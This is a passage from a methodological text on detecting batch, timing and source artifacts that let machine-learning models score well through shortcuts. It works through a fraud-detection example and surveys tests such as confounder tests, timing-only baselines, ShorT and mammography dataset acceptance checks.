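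Rules written by people can catch some bad edits. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses rules that forbid certain combinations of values, within a record or between two records, to test DiCE, a program that searches for changes that would alter a model's decision. On two datasets, every record DiCE produced broke at least one rule, and on the other two, 97.1% and 55.9% did. Moving a timestamp is a simpler task, so these rates do not apply to it directly. But the company can write similar rules, for example that no import precedes its event and that record numbers increase with import time. Moving a single payment by twelve hours would put its number out of order with thousands of other records unless the company also changed the number.

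Images have no date field to edit, except possibly in the file header. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to infer the hidden factors that would explain the original image, change one attribute, and generate a new image from the same hidden factors. A test for a scanner shortcut would have to keep the patient's anatomy and change only the scanner's effects.

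In practice, other things change as well. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that existing text-prompted editors often mix up unrelated attributes and ignore continuous ones, including in brain scans. A date is a continuous attribute. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) finds that a common way to strengthen a diffusion model's edits can also exaggerate attributes that should have stayed the same. If the edit also made a tumour more visible, a sound cancer model would appear to depend on the scanner.

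Developers can replace an explicit date in a text, but other words, such as the name of a product released that year, may still reveal the period. *iFlip* (2026) finds that two earlier editing methods often change only part of a name or make changes that do not fit the context. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, language models failed 18% of the time on average, but only 62% of the 967 failures that the researchers checked by hand were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit, such as a misspelling that made the word "capital" unrecognisable. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, adds that even a real failure does not identify a line of code to fix.

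Edits that should reverse the correct answer are harder still. In a clinical study also called *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models wrote 900 altered cases, of which only 228 (25.3%) were valid. Of the invalid ones, 57.3% did not change the answer, and 26.0% changed the case too much. Developers who use generated edits should therefore check a random sample by hand and report the number of faulty edits with the test result.

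### Putting the same sample through several batches

Laboratories can avoid artificial edits by processing the same sample more than once. Choi, Liu and colleagues (2018) did this in *Identification of usual interstitial pneumonia pattern using RNA-Seq and machine learning*, for a classifier that detects a pattern of lung scarring from gene activity in biopsies. They planned to sell the test, so it had to give consistent results in future batches.

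Before training, the researchers included the same eight samples in each of eight processing runs and dropped the 5% of genes whose measurements varied most. They then compared two finished classifiers on nine further samples, each made by pooling biopsy material. They processed each sample three times in each of three new batches and estimated how much the scores varied. The percentages are this variation as a share of the range of each classifier's scores, excluding the top and bottom 5%.

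| | Combined model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between batches | 0.28 (4.0%) | 0.10 (2.6%) |
| Variation within a batch | 0.37 (5.3%) | 0.19 (4.9%) |
| Total variation | 0.46 (6.5%) | 0.22 (5.6%) |
| AUC in cross-validation | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Choi and colleagues chose the logistic regression because its scores were more consistent, although its AUC was slightly lower. Its total variation was 0.22, against 0.46 for the combined model, but this exaggerates the difference because the combined model's scores covered a wider range. As a share of each model's range, the logistic regression's scores were clearly more consistent between batches but hardly more consistent within a batch. On 49 new patients, it had an AUC of 0.87, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.98. Choi and colleagues also put known positive and negative samples in each new batch to detect when scores began to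 vary more than a preset limit.

Repeated processing varies everything that differs between laboratory batches, including effects nobody has identified, while the patient's biology stays the same. But it covers only the steps the laboratory repeats. The eight samples used to select genes started as extracted RNA, so they could not reveal differences in how hospitals had taken or stored the biopsies. Three batches also give only a rough estimate of how much future batches will vary. Finally, a laboratory cannot run today's sample in a batch from ten years ago.

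The payments company can do something similar with software. It can take 1,000 legitimate live payments, send copies through the nightly job into a test database, and score both versions. The one-line rule would flag about 42 of the originals and all 1,000 copies. Because the job writes the copies, they carry its stamp, its record numbers and its empty device field, along with any traces the developers haven't thought of. The company needs a working copy of the job as it was when it loaded the training data, and if the job accepts only confirmed frauds, it has to label the test payments as fraud first.

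## Checks on information that should be irrelevant, to November 2026

The company needs a finished fraud model and a working copy of the nightly job to send legitimate payments through the job and compare their scores. Developers can run some checks without either. For example, they can train a simple model only on information that should be useless, such as the record number, and see whether it predicts the label. If it does, they know before training a larger model that it could use the same information.

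### A model given only the timing

A timing-only baseline is a model that receives only timing or batch information. Developers build one by collecting every field that might reflect the import: the time stamp, the hour and weekday, the record number, the row's position in the file, the name of the source, and, for each field that can be empty, a yes/no column recording whether it is. They leave out everything that describes the case itself, such as a payment amount. They train and test the baseline on the same split as the real model. Decision trees work well here because they can pick out a single hour or a run of record numbers.

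Developers can estimate the scores that chance would produce by shuffling the labels, retraining the baseline and scoring it again, several hundred times. If a customer or patient has several records with the same label, those records should still share a label after each shuffle. If the baseline scored higher with the real labels than in nearly all of the shuffled runs, timing predicts the label in this dataset.

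The baseline's score of 0.864 doesn't by itself mean that the association with the hour is spurious. To check, developers can train and test the baseline on live payments alone, which lowers its score to 0.5. A score of 0.55 would have meant that the hour carries some real information.

The real model's score should also be compared with the baseline. If timing alone gives an AUC of 0.864, a fraud model's AUC of 0.87 is almost no evidence that it has learned anything beyond the timing. Das and colleagues used this comparison to challenge membership-inference methods. A model that scores far above the baseline may still be using the timing along with other information.

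### What is left after deleting the timestamp

Suppose the company sees the 0.864 and deletes the time stamp. The device field is still empty in all 3,040 imported payments. It is also empty in 5% of live payments, whether fraudulent or not, because some customers' browsers hide the device. The field is therefore empty in 3,088 of 4,000 frauds, or 77.2%, and in 4,800 of 96,000 legitimate payments, or 5%. By the formula for a yes/no rule, flagging every payment with an empty device field gives an AUC of (1 + 0.772 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.861.

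| Rule flags a payment if | AUC for fraud in the dataset | AUC for imported against live, among frauds | AUC for fraud in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stamp is in the loading hour | 0.864 | 0.979 | 0.5 |
| The device field is empty | 0.861 | 0.975 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.879 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

If a model used only the stamp, deleting the stamp would lower its score to 0.5. But a model retrained without the stamp can switch to the device field and lose just 0.003, so developers who compared the scores before and after retraining might conclude that the stamp had never mattered.

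The usual treatment of missing values doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the company fills empty fields with the most common device, which 40% of live payments already have. All imported payments and 45% of live ones then have that device. A rule that flags it has an AUC of 0.709, and developers can no longer notice the problem by seeing empty fields.

Sarkar and Thakur (2026), in *OncoTraj*, documented a similar case in their own benchmark. It combines three sources of data on 813 lung-cancer patients who took the drug osimertinib, and one task is to predict whether the cancer will progress within 12 months. One source, the published supplement of the FLAURA trial, had no individual progression dates. Sarkar and Thakur assigned its 107 patients the trial's median of about 19 months, so all of them counted as progression-free at 12 months. The table shows how well logistic regression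 did.

| Features and patients | Test patients | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All features, including the name of the source | 110 | 0.716 (0.615 to 0.806) |
| Source name removed | 110 | 0.680 (0.581 to 0.781) |
| Source name removed, largest source only | 91 | 0.596 (0.478 to 0.714) |

They had spread each source evenly over the training and test sets, partly so that the source name would not make the test trivial. But an even spread, like a random split, preserves the association between source and label in both sets.

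Removing the name was not enough, probably because a model could still infer the source from features such as whether the tumour has a recorded mutation in the gene TP53. In the published counts, 400 of the 624 patients with a usable label in the largest source had this mutation on record, compared with only 20 of 136 in the other two sources together. A patient without a recorded mutation is therefore more likely to come from FLAURA, where every label is negative. Sarkar and Thakur regard the mutation as a real sign of poor prognosis, which is consistent with the largest source, where 60% of patients with the mutation progressed within 12 months, against 42% of those without. Across all sources the figures are 59% and 29%, but the difference between sources can account for much of the wider gap. The test sets are small, so chance may also explain part of the fall from 0.680 to 0.596.

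An earlier version of the benchmark produced AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94, which made its creators suspicious. Two features included tumour samples from after the date of prediction. The creators now run an automatic test that builds the features twice, once with a rule that ignores later records and once after deleting those records, and checks that the results are identical. This test catches data from after the prediction date, but it would not catch a source name, which is already available on that date.

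### Recovering the source from a model's internal description

In the KDD Cup 2008, Perlich and colleagues predicted the source from the ordinary features of negative cases. Researchers now often run the same test on a neural network's embedding, the list of numbers it uses internally to represent an image. They freeze the trained network and fit a simple model, called a probe, to predict the source from the embedding. This shows whether the network has kept the source, while a test on the raw data shows only whether a model could find it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a framework for such checks on medical images, gives a practical reason to test the embedding: many models may build on the same pre-trained network and inherit its shortcuts.

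Preprocessing images identically may not hide their source. Toufah and colleagues cite the abstract of a preprint by Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, in which a classifier separated three mammography sources almost perfectly after the same preprocessing. Adding positive cases from outside sources also lowered screening performance, so this case closely resembles the nightly job.

But a network can retain information about the source without using it to predict the label. *SHORTKIT-ML* seems to confuse two similar findings when its list of known shortcuts includes a scanner's identity predicting hip fracture with perfect accuracy. In their hip study, Badgeley and colleagues could predict the scanner perfectly from the image, but they needed a balanced test set to find out whether the fracture model relied on such information.

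### Whether the scores track the batch

A more direct check compares the model's scores across batches among records with the same label. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) turned this comparison into a significance test, the partial confounder test. Its null hypothesis is that the scores are independent of the batch given the true label. Veitch and colleagues derived this condition for cases where the label causes the features.

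The test needs only the label, the score and the batch of each record, so developers do not have to retrain the model. It has three steps:

1. Measure how strongly the scores and the batch are associated, as R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for.
2. Make many shuffled copies of the batch column that keep its association with the label but have no further association with the scores.
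3. Count the share of copies in which the association is at least as strong as in the real data. This share is the p-value.

For fraud, the simplest way to do the second step is to swap batch values among frauds and, separately, among legitimate payments. When the label is a number, such as a test score, Spisak fits a smooth curve that predicts the batch variable from the label. The program then repeatedly picks two records and decides at random whether to swap their batch values, with odds that depend on how well the swapped values would fit the curve.

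In the payments company's test set, the one-line rule flags all 608 frauds from the nightly job and about 8 of the 192 live ones. A thousand shuffles among the frauds would almost certainly produce no gap that large, so the p-value would be below 0.001.

Spisak checked the false-alarm rate in simulations where the scores did not depend on the batch. At the 5% significance level, the rate stayed close to 5% even when the scores were skewed or had a curved relationship with the label. It rose only when the data were extremely skewed. Partial Spearman correlation, a common alternative, gave too many false alarms when conditions were slightly less than ideal. The next table shows how often the test detected a real dependence.

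| Records | Share of the variation in scores due to the batch | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4% | 94% to 100% |
| 500 | about 4% | 84% to 100% |
| 100 | about 12% | 75% to 98% |
| 50 | about 12% | at least 50% |

Spisak then applied the test to a model that predicts people's scores on a reasoning test from brain scans of 999 volunteers, collected in successive phases of a long project. The phase accounted for 3.2% of the variation in the real scores but 7.1% of the variation in the predicted ones, with a p-value below 0.0001. People scanned later received higher predictions. Spisak suggests that the project may have attracted different volunteers as it became better known.

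The test no longer found a bias after either of two corrections for the phase, and the model's accuracy improved. In an autism dataset from many hospitals, however, the test still found a bias (p = 0.009) after correction with ComBat, the batch-correction method that Soneson and colleagues had tried. Developers can therefore use the test to check a correction as well as to find the original problem.

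The test cannot detect the worst case. If every fraud came through the nightly job and every legitimate payment was live, exchanging batches within a class would change nothing, so every copy would match the real data and the p-value would be 1 whatever the model did. In very large datasets, even a trivial dependence becomes statistically significant, so developers should report the size of the dependence along with the p-value.

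Spisak also offers a full confounder test, which checks whether the scores still track the label once the batch is known. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features* (2026), a study of brain scans, uses both tests and explains that a small p-value is evidence of bias in the partial test, but evidence in the full test that the batch does not fully explain the model's predictions. The one-line rule would not get a small p-value in the full test, because among live records it flags 4.2% of frauds and 4.2% of legitimate payments, and the nightly job contains only frauds.

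### Varying how much the model encodes

Scores can be associated with batch for a harmless reason, such as larger frauds in the nightly job. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes ShorT, a method for investigating the cause of such an association. It involves training many versions of a model that encode an attribute more or less strongly, then checking whether the model's behaviour changes with the encoding.

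Their main example is a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's age as the attribute. They added a second output that predicts age. During training, each output sends corrections back to the shared part of the network. Strengthening the corrections from the age output makes the network encode age more, and reversing their sign makes it encode age less. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings.

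For every network, they measured how strongly it encoded the patient's age and how much its rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. They measured encoding with a probe that estimated age from the frozen network, where a smaller average error meant stronger encoding. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those with larger probe errors should show smaller changes in these rates, which gives a negative correlation.

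To test the method, Brown and colleagues removed some patients from the training data to create one dataset in which age was hardly related to the diagnosis and another in which the two were more strongly related.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | almost none | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
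| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |

The experiment also shows why a probe is not enough, because networks that encoded age about equally well used it very differently. Among networks from which the probe could estimate age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

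In the data for a model that detects skin conditions, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The model encoded age strongly and detected acne less often in older patients, but changing the encoding made no significant difference to this gap (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that something other than a shortcut probably caused the unequal performance. That conclusion is fragile because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that they count as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

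To apply ShorT to the payments, the company would train the second output to predict the import job, and measure the gap between the share of nightly frauds that the model flags and the share of live frauds that it flags. If the gap closes as the encoding of the job weakens, the model was using the job. The AUC on a random split would probably fall too, because using the job raises the score on that split, so the fall would not be a reason to keep the stronger encoding.

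The method takes far more computation than Spisak's test, since it needed 125 networks for each dataset here. It detects a shortcut but does not measure how much the shortcut affects accuracy. It is also unreliable if changing the training settings does not vary the encoding widely, or if a subgroup is too small for a stable measurement.

### Predicting what an X-ray should not show

Developers can also keep the input and replace the outcome with one that the input should not reveal. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used knee X-rays to predict whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, their network could identify, with moderate accuracy, people who avoid refried beans. The network also came with saliency maps, although no part of a knee shows what someone eats.

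Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, says such a network can exploit information such as markers of the clinical site and differences in X-ray equipment. Suppose two clinics X-ray equal numbers of people, and 60% avoid beans at one and 40% at the other. A network that recognised the clinic would predict who avoids beans with an AUC of 0.6 without using anything about the knee.

Hill also reported that the network could learn the year an X-ray was taken. In an earlier conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, the group had recommended preparing the images carefully. But Dartmouth Health reports that attempts to remove the biases were only marginally successful, because the networks then used other hidden patterns.

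Diet varies with age, sex and weight, all of which can affect a knee, so some of the model's accuracy in predicting diet may reflect real differences between people. Developers should compare people who are similar in these ways before blaming the equipment. The check can also miss a model that recognises the clinic. If people at both clinics eat the same amount of beans, recognising the clinic does not help the model predict who eats them, though it might still help it predict arthritis.

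### When the follow-up stops on the same day for everyone

If an image reveals the year it was taken, that year can predict a diagnosis even if nobody imported the positive cases separately. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens in models that estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram.

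To score five-year predictions, researchers count an image as positive if doctors diagnose cancer within five years, and as negative if the woman is still free of cancer after more than five years. The records for all women end on the same date, the follow-up cutoff. An image taken in the year before the cutoff can therefore count as positive but not as negative, because nobody has yet observed the woman for five years.

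Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram at the end of 2014 and another 1,000 at the end of 2019, and doctors diagnose breast cancer in ten women from each group every year. The records end with 2020. The 2014 group provides 50 positives and 950 negatives. The 2019 group provides ten positives and no negatives, because the five-year outcomes of the other 990 women are unknown. A model that flags every image from 2019 catches 10 of the 60 positives with no false alarms, so its AUC is 0.583, even though both groups had the same risk. A payments company that counts a payment as legitimate only after 90 days without a complaint would have the same problem, because all the labelled payments from the last 90 days of its data would be frauds.

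Xu and colleagues propose several checks. The first is to calculate the share of records that are too close to the cutoff for the chosen period. The second is a probe that tries to recover the date from the image. The third is a timing-only baseline that gives later records a higher risk. The last tests the finished model and resembles Spisak's approach, since it compares records with similar outcomes. They call it outcome-conditional date concordance, or OCDC:

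OCDC = (pairs in which the later record has the higher predicted risk + ½ × tied pairs) / all matched pairs.

Two records i and j form a matched pair if

δᵢ = δⱼ, |Yᵢ − Yⱼ| ≤ w and Dᵢ > Dⱼ.

Here δ is 1 if doctors recorded a cancer and 0 otherwise, Y is the time until the diagnosis or the end of follow-up, w is the largest time difference that still counts as similar, and D is the date of the image. If the model ignores the date, OCDC should be about 0.5.

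One study used 25,511 examinations of 8,702 women between January 2013 and August 2020. The researchers made two versions of the dataset with the same images, one with outcomes up to August 2020 and the other with outcomes up to August 2025. They trained the same kind of network on each version without giving it the date. A probe recovered the year of an image with an AUC of 0.83.

| Prediction period | Date alone, before | Model, before | OCDC, before | Date alone, after | Model, after | OCDC, after |
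|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 3 years | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 4 years | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 5 years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Before follow-up was extended, the date alone predicted outcomes better than the model over every period. The model also appeared to improve over longer periods, even though the distant future should be harder to predict. With the longer follow-up, its five-year AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.68, and the apparent improvement disappeared.

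The fall of 0.18 is an imprecise measure of the shortcut, because the extension changed both the training labels and the set of images that counted in the test, and Xu and colleagues do not report how the first model did on the second version. They also used a single cohort and gave no intervals for these results. Still, the fall in OCDC to 0.49 supports their explanation, because it shows the second model no longer gave later images a higher risk than earlier ones with similar outcomes.

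OCDC can also be high because cancer really becomes more common. To separate the two explanations, they simulated 10,000 records whose features contained traces of the date but no other information about risk. The risk was constant in two of the situations below and rose over time in the third, where the latest records had about 4.5 times the risk of the earliest.

| Simulated situation | Five-year AUC before | After extending follow-up |
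|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, with a common cutoff | 0.733 | 0.497 |
| The same, with fewer recorded check-ups for recent healthy people | 0.806 | 0.513 |
| Rising risk, with a common cutoff | 0.814 | 0.581 |

Extending the follow-up removed all of the model's apparent skill where the risk was constant, but only part of it where the risk had actually changed. OCDC alone could not distinguish these situations, because it was also high in the third, at 0.739. In the real mammograms, the date alone scored only 0.52 to 0.55 after the extension, so any real change in risk was probably small. The study describes the test examinations as "de-drifted" but does not explain how the drift was removed.

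Researchers who cannot wait for more outcomes can leave out images from the five years before the cutoff. This lowered the AUC to 0.500 in the first simulation but only to 0.630 in the second, because recent healthy people still had fewer recorded check-ups. A standard statistical correction that gives more weight to people with long follow-up barely helped, because it cannot supply the missing negatives from recent years.

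### An acceptance test for mammography datasets

Toufah and colleagues combined several checks into a test that a dataset should pass before anyone trains a model on it. Each check, which they call a control, gives the same untuned decision-tree program one kind of information and measures how well the program predicts the diagnosis.

| Control | What the program receives | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Width, height, number of pixels and aspect ratio | Stop |
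| Texture | Four statistics of sharpness and contrast, after resizing | Stop |
| Batch | The name of the batch or sub-collection | Stop |
| Identifier order | The serial number in the patient's identifier | Stop |
| Single covariate | One fact about the patient, such as age | Report only |

If the AUC is above 0.60 in any of the first four checks, the study stops until someone has investigated the dataset. A high AUC for age does not stop the study, because older patients do have more cancer.

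The texture control scored 0.6275 on the whole Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD). The researchers found that 50.9% of cases were malignant in one sub-collection, D1, and 98.4% in the other. Predicting malignancy from the sub-collection's name alone gave an AUC of 0.775. They therefore kept only D1, which passed the geometry control at 0.5000 and the texture control at 0.5810. The geometry result was uninformative because all CMMD images have the same dimensions.

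They later added the identifier-order control, and D1 failed with an AUC of 0.9926. Sorting D1's cases by serial number and dividing them into ten equal groups gives malignant shares of 54%, 36%, 89%, 43%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 88%, 100% and 98%. The type of baseline matters because decision trees can treat each run of numbers separately. A model that could only raise or lower its score steadily with the serial number would have had an AUC of about 0.64, estimated from the ten shares.

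The serial number is a problem for any model that receives it or the order of the files. Toufah and colleagues did not test whether this order can be predicted from the images themselves, so there is no evidence that it can. A source-prediction test could help settle this. Using only the malignant cases, researchers would check whether a model can predict from each image which part of the sequence it came from.

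In the other dataset that failed badly, KAU-BCMD from King Abdulaziz University, image dimensions separated suspicious from normal cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.979 in the public copy. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as a normal one. Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels removed this difference, but the texture control still scored 0.847. Most normal images were 3,584 pixels high and most suspicious ones 578, so resizing shrank the normal ones 16-fold and the suspicious ones less than three-fold. Toufah and colleagues think resizing cannot remove the effects of the two classes' different histories, because they still differ in detail and compression marks. They did not test this explanation further. Using only small images did not help either, and gave a score of 0.980.

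The test itself warrants caution. The study is a preprint by employees of Qanary, a company that develops mammography software, and two of them have applied for a patent on checks of this kind. The researchers fixed the geometry and texture controls and the 0.60 limit in an internal protocol before examining CMMD, but added the batch and identifier controls after seeing results. They also decided afterwards to judge some datasets by an average over 20 random splits. A third collection, CBIS-DDSM, fails on geometry by that average, but its two parts would pass on their official splits, with scores of 0.588 and 0.563. The study does not measure how much any failed control would inflate a cancer model's score.

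### Where to set the limit, and what a pass leaves open

Toufah and colleagues defend the 0.60 threshold partly by noting that scores near chance had a standard deviation of at most 0.022 across random splits. But repeated splits reuse the same patients, so this understates how much scores would vary between different samples of patients. With 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in the test set, the score of a control with no predictive value has a standard error of about 0.065. Such a control would exceed 0.60 by chance about 6% of the time, and at least one of five independent controls would do so about 27% of the time.

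The same limit is too lenient for a large dataset. If the nightly job had loaded only 760 of the company's 4,000 frauds and left a trace on those records alone, the trace would identify 19% of all frauds with certainty. Its AUC would be only 0.595, however, so the dataset would pass. The company's test set has 800 frauds and 19,200 legitimate payments, so the standard error is about 0.01 and this AUC would be more than nine standard errors above chance. The company should report the AUC with a confidence interval and investigate any clear excess over 0.5, rather than rely on a fixed limit alone.

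The choice of limit also affects the verdicts on the mammography datasets. Of 24 results that could stop a study, 14 exceeded a limit of 0.60. Lowering the limit to 0.55 would raise that number to 16, and raising it to 0.70 would reduce it to ten. The two worst datasets fail at every limit in this range. VinDr-Mammo, which scored 0.573 on geometry, passes at 0.60 but fails at 0.55.

A control can also exceed the limit because its information is relevant after all. The CBIS-DDSM images are scans of film cropped to the breast, so their dimensions may partly reflect breast size. As with the hour of a payment, developers can look for the same association within a single source. If it persists, the difference between sources cannot fully explain it.

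A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. It means only that one program found nothing in the fields it was given, and D1 passed until someone thought to check the serial number. A pass can also come from a lack of contrast, as with CMMD's identical image dimensions, or from complete overlap between batch and label, as in Spisak's test. Developers should confirm that each control could have failed, for example by planting a known trace in a copy of the data and running the control again. This adds little time to checks on file headers, since Toufah and colleagues read the headers of 10,229 files in about four minutes.
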